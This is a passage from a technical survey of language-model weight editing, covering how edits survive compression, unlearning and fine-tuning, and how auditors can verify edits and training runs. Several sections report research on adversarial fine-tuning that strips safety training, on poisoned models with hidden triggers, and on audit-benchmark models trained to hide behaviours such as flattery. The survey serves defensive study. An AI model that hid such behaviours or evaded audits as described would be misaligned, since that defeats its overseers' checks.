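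The test used GPT-2 XL and ten parties, each with 500 CounterFact edits. The last column gives the size of the update's component outside the null space, relative to the size of the whole update.

| Method | Efficacy (%) | Specificity (%) | Outside the null space (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, one party | 97.1 | 64.4 | about 0 |
| AlphaEdit, CollabEdit weights | 79.7 | 60.2 | 14.0 |
| AlphaEdit, plain average | 31.2 | 77.2 | about 0 |
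| AlphaEdit, plain sum | 51.2 | 51.1 | about 0 |
| FedAlphaEdit | 94.7 | 66.4 | about 0 |
| MEMIT, one party | 90.8 | 64.4 | 26.6 |

The plain average keeps the guarantee but gives each party only a tenth of its intended change. The plain sum also keeps it, but overlapping edits add up to too large a change, and specificity suffers badly even though the update stays in the null space. MEMIT has the same specificity as AlphaEdit, even though over a quarter of its update falls outside the null space. Staying inside the approximate null space is evidently neither sufficient nor necessary for good specificity, so the 14% leak may not have caused the lower specificity under CollabEdit's weights.

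FedAlphaEdit's theorem assumes that all parties compute their keys from the same model state. This assumption fails when an edit spans several layers, because changing an early layer alters the keys that reach later ones. The merged update differed from the single-party update by 45% of its size with five edited layers and by 1.8% with one. In the one-layer test, efficacy was within 0.1 points of the single-party result.

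### Compression and unlearning

Compression can undo a removal edit as well. The first removal example in this topic's algebra produced the matrix

Suppose removing the direction r = (0.6, 0.8) from a weight matrix leaves [[0.8, −0.8], [−0.6, 0.6]], which writes nothing along r. Pruning, a form of compression that sets small weights to zero, might turn it into [[0.8, −0.8], [0, 0]]. The pruned matrix's columns have projections of 0.48 and −0.48 on r, so the theorem's conclusion no longer holds. Removing r after pruning restores the guarantee but fills in some of the zeros.

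Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, measured how editing, compression and unlearning interact in 417 combinations, mostly on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The editing methods were MEMIT, fine-tuning and LoRA, each correcting 50 answers at a time. The compression methods were pruning and quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Unlearning aimed to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, and they tested it with a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. They applied each pair of methods in both orders.

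When a model was edited with MEMIT and then a quarter of its weights were pruned with a method called Wanda, 70.1% of the edits succeeded. In the reverse order, 94.6% did. Scores on MMLU, a general exam, were 58.9% and 59.2%, too close to reveal this difference. LoRA edits combined poorly with GPTQ, a quantization method, with a success rate of 58% in the better order and 21% in the worse.

How much the order of editing and unlearning mattered depended on the unlearning method. With RMU, which disrupts the model's internal vectors for hazardous topics, the order changed MEMIT's success rate by only about one point, even when both methods changed the same layers. With gradient difference, which trains the model to make hazardous answers less likely while keeping its performance on other text, the order changed it by 40 points. Compressing the model first also made unlearning somewhat harder.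 The score on the hazardous-knowledge exam fell from 58% for the unedited model to 28.5% when RMU came before compression with Wanda, and to 31.9% when RMU came after.

No one has proved that a MEMIT edit survives pruning or unlearning, so these failures do not break a proven guarantee. They also vary between models. The 24-point gap between applying MEMIT before Wanda and applying it after shrank to 5 points on the chat version of Llama 3 and to at most 1 point on Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B.

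Kolbeinsson and colleagues also tried all six orders of Wanda, RMU and MEMIT, and recommend compressing first, unlearning second and editing last. In that order, 99.2% of edits succeeded on the base model and 86.7% on the chat version. Editing the chat version before unlearning raised edit success to 99.1% but left more hazardous knowledge in place (34.7% on the exam instead of 31.5%). The results for pairs of methods did not predict the results for all three well. Pruning after MEMIT had made many of the base model's edits fail, but when RMU came between the two, 99.5% of edits succeeded.

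## Do edits survive later fine-tuning?

Most edited models are eventually fine-tuned, either by a developer adding a skill or by someone else who has downloaded the weights. The theorems about removed directions, erased concepts and preserved keys don't cover this step, because each applies to one particular set of weights and fine-tuning changes the weights. In experiments, some edits survive almost intact and others mostly disappear, and we can't predict from the proofs which edits will survive.

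### What training can undo

Take the matrix W′ = [[0.8, −0.8], [−0.6, 0.6]], which writes nothing along r = (0.6, 0.8). If later training adds a change D, then

rᵀ(W′ + D) = rᵀD,

because rᵀW′ is zero. Any part of D that lies along r therefore shows up in the output. The change D = [[0.1, 0.2], [0.05, 0.1]], for instance, gives rᵀD = (0.1, 0.2). For the input (1, 2), the projection on r rises from 0 to 0.5, a sixteenth of what it was before the edit.

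Anyone who has the new weights can check for this, and one multiplication repairs it:

(I − rrᵀ)(W′ + D) = W′ + (I − rrᵀ)D.

The repair keeps everything that training added to the matrix except the part along r. A developer can also project every update during training, or clip the weights to a locally invariant domain. But whoever holds the weights has to choose to take these steps. Restoring the condition also doesn't guarantee that r still represents toxicity in the retrained model.

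Fact edits are more exposed. They make the matrix return v\* for one key k\*, and the key comes from earlier layers, which training may also change. If the new key is k′, the matrix returns

(W′ + D)k′ = v\* + W′(k′ − k\*) + Dk′.

Freezing the edited matrix removes the last term but not the middle one. (A removal edit has no middle term, because its proof holds for every input.) To keep v\* exactly, the developer has to freeze the edited layer and everything before it, but fine-tuning may still change how later layers use v\*. Repair is also harder, because the developer needs a list of the edited facts and has to rerun the editor, including the search for target values.

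### How many edits last

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested 254 configurations of models, editors and fine-tuning methods. They edited between 100 and 10,000 facts, then fine-tuned the models, mostly on commonsense questions unrelated to the edits. The table shows success rates on zsRE, a question-answering dataset where the model must produce the new answer itself.

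| Model | Editor | 100 edits (%): before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning | 10,000 edits (%): before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 88.8 | 98.0 | 96.6 | 66.5 | 89.4 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 98.5 | 89.8 | 50.0 | 74.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 80.0 | 58.4 | 81.2 | 62.6 | 20.3 | 63.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 97.2 | 67.8 | 18.0 | 62.3 | 25.8 | 22.1 |
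| Llama 2 (7B) | MEMIT | 86.0 | 76.3 | 22.7 | 48.6 | 48.6 | 14.0 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | AlphaEdit | 93.3 | 58.0 | 21.8 | 84.3 | 46.0 | 24.4 |

LoRA usually lowered AlphaEdit's score more than MEMIT's. With 100 edits on Llama 2, MEMIT lost 9.73 points and AlphaEdit lost 35.37. With 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit fell from 93.23% to 50.45%. The paper's text calls this the largest decrease, but its own table shows larger ones under full fine-tuning, such as AlphaEdit's fall from 97.2% to 18.0% on GPT-2 XL. AlphaEdit also started higher. With 10,000 edits on Llama 2, it was 36 points ahead of MEMIT before LoRA, and afterwards the two were within three points of each other.

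Full fine-tuning left 100 edits on GPT-J nearly untouched with either editor, and MEMIT's success rate on GPT-2 XL rose slightly after it, but it destroyed most edits on Llama 2. Cheng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning removes more edits than LoRA on average, although on GPT-J LoRA removed more. The comparison doesn't control for how far each method moved the weights, which could easily matter more than the choice of method.

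Fine-tuning can break some edits and make others work, but the success rate shows only the net change. The paper therefore also introduces the edit flip ratio, the share of initially successful edits that fail after fine-tuning. Suppose 90 of 100 edits work at first, and fine-tuning breaks 20 of them but makes the 10 that had failed work. The success rate falls by only 10 points, but the flip ratio is 20/90, or 22%. Fine-tuning does sometimes make a failed edit work. One edit was meant to make English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited model answered "United States" at first and "English" only after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suspect that another edit in the same batch had been suppressing the intended answer.

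The reported flip ratios are hard to reconcile with the success rates, though. For 10,000 AlphaEdit edits on GPT-J, success fell from 89.8% to 50.0% after LoRA, so at least 44% of the successful edits must have flipped, but the reported ratio is 25.27%. Perhaps the two measures score partly correct answers differently. It seems safer to rely on the success rates.

### Are unused directions unprotected?

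Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit loses more of its edits because it stores them in a null space of little-used directions. Changing the matrix along these directions hardly affects the fine-tuning loss, so training can overwrite the facts stored there.

The lack of a penalty can't be the full explanation, because something must also push the weights in those directions, and plain gradient descent does not. Each row of its update to a matrix is a combination of the training inputs, so it has no component along a direction orthogonal to all of them. Suppose a matrix has one output, every fine-tuning input lies along (1, 0), and the edit is stored along (0, 1). Each step then changes only the first weight, so the edit survives.

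LoRA can change weights in directions absent from the training inputs. In its product BA, A normally starts as random numbers and B as zero. If A starts as (0.6, 0.8) and training moves B to 0.5, the second weight changes by 0.4, even though no training input used it. Adam's updates can also leave the training inputs' directions, just as they departed from the projected gradient in the earlier example. So the hypothesis is plausible for the methods that Cheng and colleagues used, but none of their experiments isolates it. It also doesn't easily explain why AlphaEdit's edits mostly survived full fine-tuning in GPT-J. Yang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's projector is almost the identity matrix at its default setting, so its edits may not occupy special directions.

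A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning overrides the edits because it changes the model more. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the models' internal vectors much further than editing did, and in more layers. Edits that later disappeared had also produced smaller shifts than edits that lasted. Cheng and colleagues propose projecting fine-tuning updates away from the edits, which amounts to adding the edited facts' keys to the preserved list.

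### Which layers to freeze

Fine-tuning can weaken edits even when the edited matrices do not change. In Cheng and colleagues' test with 100 AlphaEdit edits on Llama 2, training only the unedited layers lowered success on CounterFact from 96% to 72%. Training only the edited layers lowered it to 66%.

The paper also reports that success after training all layers was 98.00% for 100 edits and 90.55% for 1,000, and concludes that training only some layers removes more edits. This is probably a mistake, because its main table lists exactly the same figures for GPT-2 XL after DoRA, a variant of LoRA. For Llama 2 after DoRA, the table lists 61.00% and 56.90%. If the Llama 2 figures are the right ones, training all layers removed slightly more edits than training some of them, as one would expect.

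Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, got better results by freezing layers. They edited an early layer of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, then froze every layer up to a chosen depth and fine-tuned the rest. More edits survived when they froze more layers. When they fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th, edited facts lasted as well as facts the model had learned originally.

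The two results are consistent because the keys changed in only one of them. Wen and Zhang froze everything up to the edited layer, so the key stayed at k\* and the matrix still returned exactly v\*. Cheng and colleagues also trained layers before the edited ones, which changed the keys. However, with fewer trainable layers, Wen and Zhang needed more passes through the data to reach the same loss, and freezing would leave little to train in a model with edits in many layers.

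### Edited facts and original ones

Fine-tuning can also erase knowledge from a model's original training, so some loss of edited facts is unsurprising. Wen and Zhang therefore compared the loss of edited facts with the loss of original ones. They took 50 facts that were well established in GPT-2 XL, replaced them with false ones, and tracked another 100 well-established facts that they left unedited. Then they fine-tuned the model on web text, short factual statements, film reviews to classify, or instructions with answers. They removed training texts that mentioned the tested facts so that the data would not directly contradict the edits.

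About 80% of the original facts survived, whatever the editor or the training data. Edited facts generally did worse, by an amount that depended on the editor and the data. ROME's edits lasted poorly in three of the four settings but did best of all when the training data consisted of short factual statements, the format in which ROME had written them. MALMEN uses a separately trained network to produce the weight change, and its edits lasted about as well as original facts except in that setting.

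In one example of this decay, the unedited model completed "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" as "Microsoft" with 26% probability. ROME changed the answer to "Apple".

| Passes through the web text | Probability of "Apple" (%) | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2 | Apple |
| 0.4 | 29.7 | Apple |
| 0.8 | 12.6 | Intel |
| 1.2 | 4.9 | Intel |
| 2 | below 8 | Intel |

The model never returned to "Microsoft". Cheng and colleagues saw the same thing in some of their erased edits. One edit had changed an engraver's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model said London. Fine-tuning that removes an edit does not necessarily restore the original answer, so a developer who relies on it to clean up a malicious edit may get another wrong answer.

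High confidence evidently doesn't make a fact durable. Edited answers had an average probability above 99% before fine-tuning, compared with about 60% for original facts, yet the original facts lasted better. Wen and Zhang think this is because the model learned the original facts from many different phrasings and stores them across many layers, whereas an edit uses one phrasing and few layers. Their edits were also false, which may have made them less durable. For example, the model still held a good deal of information about Windows that fits badly with the answer "Apple". A correction that agrees with the rest of a model's knowledge might last longer.

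### Erased concepts that come back

In image generators, the closed-form edit survived later fine-tuning better than the gradient-trained methods did. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (*Unstable Unlearning*, 2024) used seven methods to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on harmless pictures of other things. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained on pictures of different celebrities. They call the return of an erased concept "concept resurgence". The table shows how often classifiers still found the unwanted content in the generated pictures. UCE is the closed-form editor described earlier, ESD and EraseDiff use gradient training, and MACE combines a formula with LoRA.

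| Unwanted content found (%) | Celebrities: before | After fine-tuning | Objects: before | After fine-tuning | Unsafe content: before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 64.9 | 67.0 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 | 54.7 | 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 87.6 |

Fine-tuning barely changed UCE's erasures of celebrities and objects. Its results on unsafe content were also stable, but that is weaker evidence that its edits last, because UCE had removed so little of that content to begin with. After fine-tuning, some models, including some edited with UCE, drew an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car instead of an aeroplane.

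UCE's durability probably comes from its objective rather than the formula used to compute the edit. Suriyakumar and colleagues conjecture that UCE lasts because it maps the target directly to a more general concept, such as "a person" for a named celebrity. EraseDiff started at zero and still failed, so how thoroughly a method first erased the concept doesn't explain the difference. The choice of layers doesn't fully explain it either, because ESD's erasures came back even when it was restricted to the attention matrices that process the prompt, the only ones UCE changes. If UCE's least-squares problem has a unique minimum, gradient descent on the same problem would find the same weights, and they would be equally durable.

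Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, for a generator that consists of a single matrix W. Such models learn to predict the noise ε in a noisy picture

x = √α x₀ + √(1 − α) ε,

where x₀ is the clean picture and α is below 1. Let P project onto the erased subspace, and suppose the erasure was perfect, so that PW = 0. The gradient of the average squared error is 2(WΣ − √(1 − α) I), where Σ is the average of xxᵀ. Multiplying by P leaves

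−2√(1 − α) P,

which is never zero. The first step of training therefore already breaks the condition PW = 0. (The paper states a weaker bound that depends on how much the fine-tuning gradients overlap with the erased subspace.)

This proves that the condition on the weights fails, but not that the concept returns. Noise has components in every direction, including the erased ones, so if the training pictures contain nothing in the erased subspace, the matrix learns to treat anything there as noise and remove it. The evidence that concepts return comes from the experiments.

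### Safeguards installed by training

Edits are not unusually fragile compared with safety training, which later fine-tuning can also weaken. In Kim and colleagues' results, discussed above, ordinary fine-tuning weakened Llama 2's refusals. Even models built solely for safety can be affected. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three "guard models", which screen requests to other AI systems, on 2,000 harmless instructions. One of them, Granite Guardian, refused 85% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and none afterwards. The test had only 20 such prompts, and the model's answers became too incoherent to count as either refusal or help.

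Developers can reduce this erosion by constraining training, much as they can constrain edits. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the refusal direction drifts during ordinary instruction training, and that penalizing changes in the projection onto it reduces the drift but doesn't rule it out. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) reports that with GuardSpace, one of the null-space methods mentioned earlier, harmfulness stayed low even when a fifth of the training data was unsafe, and most of the benefit came from the projector.

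These methods help only when the person fine-tuning the model wants to keep the safeguards, since anyone who wants to remove them can leave the conditions out. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) find that dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently been enough to undo the best safety training and unlearning. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but the best result that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps. Casper and colleagues write that any safeguard can be undone with enough data and training, so a defence can only increase the amount needed.

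Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data seems to work better than suppressing it later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge, but it did weaken safeguards added after training. This resistance depends on the attack, however. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that some settings of the learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps, defeated every earlier defence tested, including a model trained on filtered data.

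Rosati and colleagues also come closest to a theorem about how an edit affects later training. Gradient descent becomes unstable when its steps are too large for the curvature of the loss. In the two-unknown problem at the start, the largest curvature was 6, so the step size had to stay below 2/6, or one third. A defender can therefore slow training by raising the curvature, which forces smaller steps. Their method, SpecDef, is a one-shot edit that does this by using a formula to rescale some weights and compensate elsewhere in the model, so the model's answers stay the same apart from rounding. In their tests, sufficiently strong versions made harmful fine-tuning break down at every learning rate they tried.

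The guarantee holds only against people who are not trying to get around it. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows enough can restore fast training, and that the work required grows only in proportion to the model's size. The result covers a broad class of defences that slow training, including their own, and they conclude that lasting protection would need a different principle. Erasure does not provide one. Sharma and Khattar conclude that a valid certificate of linear erasure describes a model's current representations and does not make an openly released model resistant to tampering.

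## What can an outside auditor check?

Later training, pruning or merging can break a condition that held right after an edit, so anyone who relies on the condition has to check the weights in use. An audit can check whether the developer followed the declared procedure, whether the stated condition holds, and whether the model behaves safely. A model can pass the first two checks without being safe. For example, a developer could pick a random direction, declare an edit that removes it, apply the edit correctly and publish everything. The edit would pass both, but when Duan and colleagues removed random directions from a model, its toxicity score did not fall.

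Running the procedure does not guarantee that the condition holds. AlphaEdit's projector is approximate, so the outputs for preserved keys can change even when the method is run exactly as published. The condition can also hold without the procedure, as when a fine-tuned matrix has no output along r even though nobody used the removal formula.

### Auditing a declared edit

| Step | What the auditor needs | What the step establishes |
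|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain both versions of the weights | The weights before and after the edit, and a fingerprint of the model in use | Which weights the audit is about |
| 2. Subtract one version from the other | Both versions | Whether only the named matrices changed |
| 3. Find the rank of each difference | The changed matrices | Whether the change has more independent parts than declared |
| 4. Recompute the update | Also the direction, or the keys, target values and settings | Whether the declared formula accounts for the whole change |
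| 5. Measure the remaining projection | The edited matrix and the direction | Whether the matrix still writes along r, for any input |
| 6. Measure the leakage | The difference and a set of preserved keys | How far the outputs for those keys moved |
| 7. Compare the results with a rounding tolerance | The number format of the weights | Whether rounding can explain what is left |

The fingerprint in step 1 is a short code computed from the weights, and it changes if any weight changes. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the auditor has to trust whoever reports the code.

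For an example of the other steps, take W = [[2, 1], [1, 3]] and r = (0.6, 0.8) again. Removing r gives W′ = [[0.8, −0.8], [−0.6, 0.6]], so the difference is

W′ − W = [[−1.2, −1.8], [−1.6, −2.4]].

The difference between the edited and original matrices has columns −2r and −3r, so it has rank one, and an auditor could recover r (up to its sign) without being told it. Recomputing −r rᵀW gives the same four numbers, so the edited matrix contains no undeclared change.

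If the developer stores W′ in bfloat16, rounding shifts its entries slightly, so the difference strictly speaking has rank two. Its singular values, which measure the strength of its independent parts, are about 3.6 and 0.002. Rounding changes entries of this size by at most e ≈ 0.00195 each. In a matrix with m rows and n columns, such errors can produce an extra singular value of at most e√(mn), which is 0.0039 here, so rounding can explain the 0.002.

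In a matrix with millions of entries, this worst-case tolerance is loose enough to hide a deliberate change. An auditor can apply a stricter test by recomputing the edit in double precision, rounding the result to the storage format, and looking for stored entries that differ from it by more than one rounding step. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hawkeye* that a malicious provider might exploit any rule that dismisses small discrepancies as harmless. Concept erasure needs extra care because a classifier can recover a label from very small values left along the erased direction.

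Fact edits take more work to recompute. The auditor gets the keys by running the old model on the published texts, but the target values come from a gradient search, so the auditor must either repeat the search or accept the published values and test what the model answers. The summary of preserved keys, C₀, has 14,336 × 14,336 entries in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. That is about 3.5 times as many as the edited matrix has, so it is easier to publish the texts behind it. Inverting such a matrix can also magnify rounding errors. For MEMIT, the auditor can avoid the inversion by putting the delivered change into the equation it should solve,

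Δ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = RK₁ᵀ,

and measuring how far the two sides differ.

For the leakage, auditors should add keys from texts of their own choosing, because the developer's list may omit whatever matters most to them.

### The same checks on a fine-tuned model

The linear checks work just as well after fine-tuning. An auditor can subtract the original weights from the new ones to see which matrices changed. Full fine-tuning usually changes nearly all of them, while LoRA changes only the chosen ones. A LoRA change of rank 16 passes a test for rank 16 or less, so a low rank does not show that a formula produced the change.

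Unlike a removal edit, gradient fine-tuning gives the auditor no short description from which to recompute the whole change. The edited matrix in Llama 3 has 4,096 × 14,336 entries, or about 59 million. A removal edit may change all of them, but the auditor can recompute it from the old matrix and the 4,096 numbers in r. The two thin matrices of a rank-16 LoRA are also compact, with about 295,000 numbers, but multiplying them only reproduces the change that training made. It doesn't reveal which data or objective produced it. To check that, the auditor has to rerun the training with the same data in the same order, the same settings and the same random numbers.

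### Why training is hard to repeat

*SciCheck* (2026) points out that two runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights produce different, equally valid weights, so there is no single correct result to compare against. If the developer fixes the starting state and the order of the data in advance, an auditor can repeat a few steps, but the results will match only to within rounding error.

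The rounding differs because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. In a 16-bit example from Badash and colleagues, adding 1 to (65,504 − 65,504) gives 1, but adding (−65,504 + 1) to 65,504 gives 0, because −65,503 rounds to −65,504. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts, and different chips combine the parts differently. In one test, the same product of two four-number vectors came out as 0 on one Nvidia GPU and 0.0020 on another. An edit goes through this arithmetic once, while in training each step's errors carry into the next.

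Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) list further causes in *OPEN-1B*: chips differ in how often they round when they multiply and add, how they treat numbers very close to zero, and how they generate random numbers. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), careful settings can make training repeatable on one platform and software release, but generally can't make it match bit for bit across different hardware or software versions.

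One remedy is to imitate the original chip. Hawkeye uses an ordinary processor to exactly reproduce the matrix multiplications of three Nvidia GPU designs, and it matched every large multiplication in the tests. The developer doesn't have to change anything, but the auditor must know which GPU ran the original computation. Hawkeye covers only matrix multiplication, so a full replay would also have to reproduce the other operations exactly.

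Donaghy and colleagues instead force every machine to calculate in the same order. They trained a 1.6-billion-weight model this way on 400 billion tokens, and anyone can replay a single training step on ordinary hardware and compare the result bit for bit. Since nobody can replay the whole run on one machine, they propose that many auditors each check some of the steps. Fine-tuning runs should be easier to cover because they are usually much shorter than a full training run like this one. A successful replay shows that the declared data produced the weights, but that data may still teach the model something harmful.

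### Proofs that training took place

Proof-of-learning requires less computation. The developer saves intermediate versions of the model, and the auditor replays only some of the stretches between them, so the evidence is statistical. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) log a fingerprint of every training step and replay a random 1%. With replay alone, a developer who falsified 100 steps would escape detection about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one who falsified 500 would escape less than 1% of the time. In their tests, the method caught nearly every change to the data that was large enough to poison a model. But the fast version relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the developer's own machine and signs the log, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge, copy or alter it.

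A zero-knowledge proof requires no such trust. It lets the auditor check that a calculation was correct without seeing the weights or the data. The developer first publishes commitments, which are fingerprints that tie the developer to specific weights and data, and then proves that the calculation used exactly those. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to LoRA and proves that the forward pass, gradients and weight update of each step were computed correctly. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also proves LoRA steps, and combines the proofs into one certificate for a whole run.

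*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well the finished model scores on a test, but nothing about how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't tailor the model to them.

| Work | What the auditor learns | Model size (weights) | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donaghy and colleagues | Any replayed step is exact | 1.6 billion | About 5 times ordinary training |
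| Liu and Sharma | The logged steps are probably genuine | 0.1 to 2 billion | At most 1.19 times the ordinary time at 2 billion |
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step on one example is correct | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 for commitments |
| Akgül and colleagues | One LoRA step is correct | Not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | The score on 512 tokens of text is correct | 1.1 to 1.5 billion; 13 billion | 41 to 59 seconds; 131 seconds |

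An auditor can check a zero-knowledge proof of a LoRA step in under four seconds, but producing the proof takes much longer. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving a LoRA step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. At the speeds Liao and colleagues measured, proving 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours on one GPU, not counting the commitments, and real fine-tuning usually processes many examples per step. The proofs also cover a version of the calculation in whole or fixed-point numbers, not the floating-point arithmetic that developers normally use.

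Liang and colleagues calculated their times by adding up separate measurements of operations on artificial inputs, rather than by timing complete proofs. Their approach is most directly relevant to behaviour. It works equally well for edited and fine-tuned models, but it has the same sampling limits as any other test. Liang and colleagues warn against treating its certificates as a broader guarantee of safety.

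A developer could in principle also prove an edit's condition without revealing the weights. The condition, rᵀW′ = 0, involves a single matrix product, and Xia and colleagues describe a standard protocol for proving matrix products with computation proportional to the size of the matrix. This should take far less computation than proving a training step, which involves the whole model.

### Reading a change from the weights

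An auditor who has no description or log of a change can still try to infer its effect from the weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of two language models, 190 million per model, as plain text. One model had learned from planted examples to produce gibberish after a trigger word. Astra had to identify this poisoned model without running any code.

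When the planted examples had been mixed in throughout training, Astra was right in all 10 runs. It noticed that the vectors for some rare tokens had been trained in the poisoned model but still looked freshly initialised in the clean one. When the poisoning came from later fine-tuning, Astra was right in only 7 of 10 runs. Guessing does at least that well 17% of the time, and Goworek and colleagues don't count the result as good evidence of skill. This case is harder to audit because the poisoned model differed from the clean one only by small changes spread across all its weights. Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop early.

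In another test, Astra was given two LoRA adapters and identified the malicious one in 23 of 32 trials. Guessing would do this well about 1% of the time if the trials were independent, but they weren't, because they all used the same four adapters. With adapters that misbehaved only after a trigger, Astra did no better than chance. It never found a trigger or described the malicious behaviour in these tests.

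Weights written from a plan are much easier to read than trained weights. Astra also wrote the weights of a small network that plays the game Breakout, without any training. Two models then independently translated those weights into short programs, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. A short description accounted for the network's behaviour, as it does with a declared edit.

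*WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) trains a model to describe its own changes. It builds on an existing method that trains a LoRA add-on, called an introspector, on many fine-tuned models whose changes are known. When an auditor adds the introspector to another model fine-tuned from the same base, that model answers questions about what it learned. *WaXup* enlarges the training set by averaging the weights of pairs of fine-tuned models and combining their descriptions.

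Boëlle and colleagues tested WaXup on AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each with 14 billion weights, that have a hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and are trained not to admit it. WaXup raised the share of answers that named the hidden behaviour by 4.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to 20%. An auditor who asks many questions may therefore get the right answer at least once, but would still have to recognise it among the wrong ones. For the hardest group of models, the gain was only 0.36 percentage points. An introspector also works only for the base model it was trained on, and Boëlle and colleagues expect difficulties with models whose training differs more from its examples, such as those trained with reinforcement learning.

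## How do edits and fine-tuning compare when tested as safety measures?

An auditor can confirm that an edit removed a direction, but only tests can show whether the model became safer. In published tests, edits have often matched or beaten fine-tuning while using less data. But few of these studies included a model fine-tuned on the same data for comparison.

### Removing toxicity with few examples

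ProFS, the toxicity edit by Uppaal and colleagues, has the most direct comparison with training. It starts from pairs of texts, each with a harmless sentence from Wikipedia and a toxic counterpart that a language model generated. For each layer it edits, the method works in four steps:

1. Compute a vector for every sentence, and subtract the harmless vector in each pair from the toxic one.
2. Remove from each difference the part that lies along the average harmless vector, which mostly represents common words.
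3. Stack the differences as the rows of a matrix T, and use singular value decomposition to find the k orthogonal directions along which the rows extend most.
4. Project these directions out of the layer's second MLP matrix.

In GPT-2, the top two directions corresponded to obscenities and the next two to topics such as politics, so setting k to 4 would have removed harmless content too. Uppaal and colleagues chose k by cross-validation, which gave 2 for GPT-2 and 10 for the other models.

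The table compares ProFS with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the other. ProFS used 500 pairs and DPO used 2,000. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better in both halves of the table.

| Model | Toxicity (%): original | DPO | ProFS | Perplexity: original | DPO | ProFS |
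|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.0 | 36.4 | 26.8 | 29.7 | 29.9 | 32.5 |
| Mistral (7B) | 42.5 | 36.4 | 30.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-SFT (7B) | 33.5 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| OPT (6.7B) | 46.5 | 45.3 | 43.5 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 45.3 | 43.7 | 37.4 | 13.2 | 14.0 | 14.5 |

ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO on four of the five models, with a quarter of the data. On GPT-2, 50 pairs were enough for a large reduction. But ProFS also raised perplexity more than DPO did on every model except OPT. DPO ran with default settings and stopped when its validation loss stopped improving. A stronger run might have lowered toxicity further with a similar rise in perplexity, so the table doesn't show which method reduces toxicity more for the same increase in perplexity.

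### Why wrong labels do so little harm

Uppaal and colleagues also swapped the labels of up to half the pairs, so that the toxic text counted as the harmless one. This made DPO worse but hardly affected ProFS. The directions that ProFS finds depend only on

TᵀT = Σ tᵢtᵢᵀ,

where tᵢ is the difference for pair i. Swapping the labels turns tᵢ into −tᵢ, and the two minus signs cancel. Suppose two pairs both have the difference (2, 0). If one is mislabelled, the differences become (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Their average is zero, so a method that averages differences finds nothing, but TᵀT still has an 8 in its first entry and zeros elsewhere. (The invariance isn't quite exact, because mislabelled toxic texts also enter the average that step 2 removes.)

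By the same argument, ProFS would make nearly the same edit if every label were wrong, whereas DPO would train the model to be toxic. ProFS depends on which texts are paired but hardly at all on which one is labelled better, because it removes a direction altogether. An edit that pushes a model towards one side, such as ROSI, needs the correct sign.

### Is ProFS a denoised DPO step?

Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS resembles a single step of DPO with the noise filtered out. They consider a simplified model in which one matrix W connects an internal vector x to the next word, and the probability of word y is proportional to exp(w_yᵀWx), where w_y is that word's output vector. Apart from its sign and scale, the first DPO gradient is then

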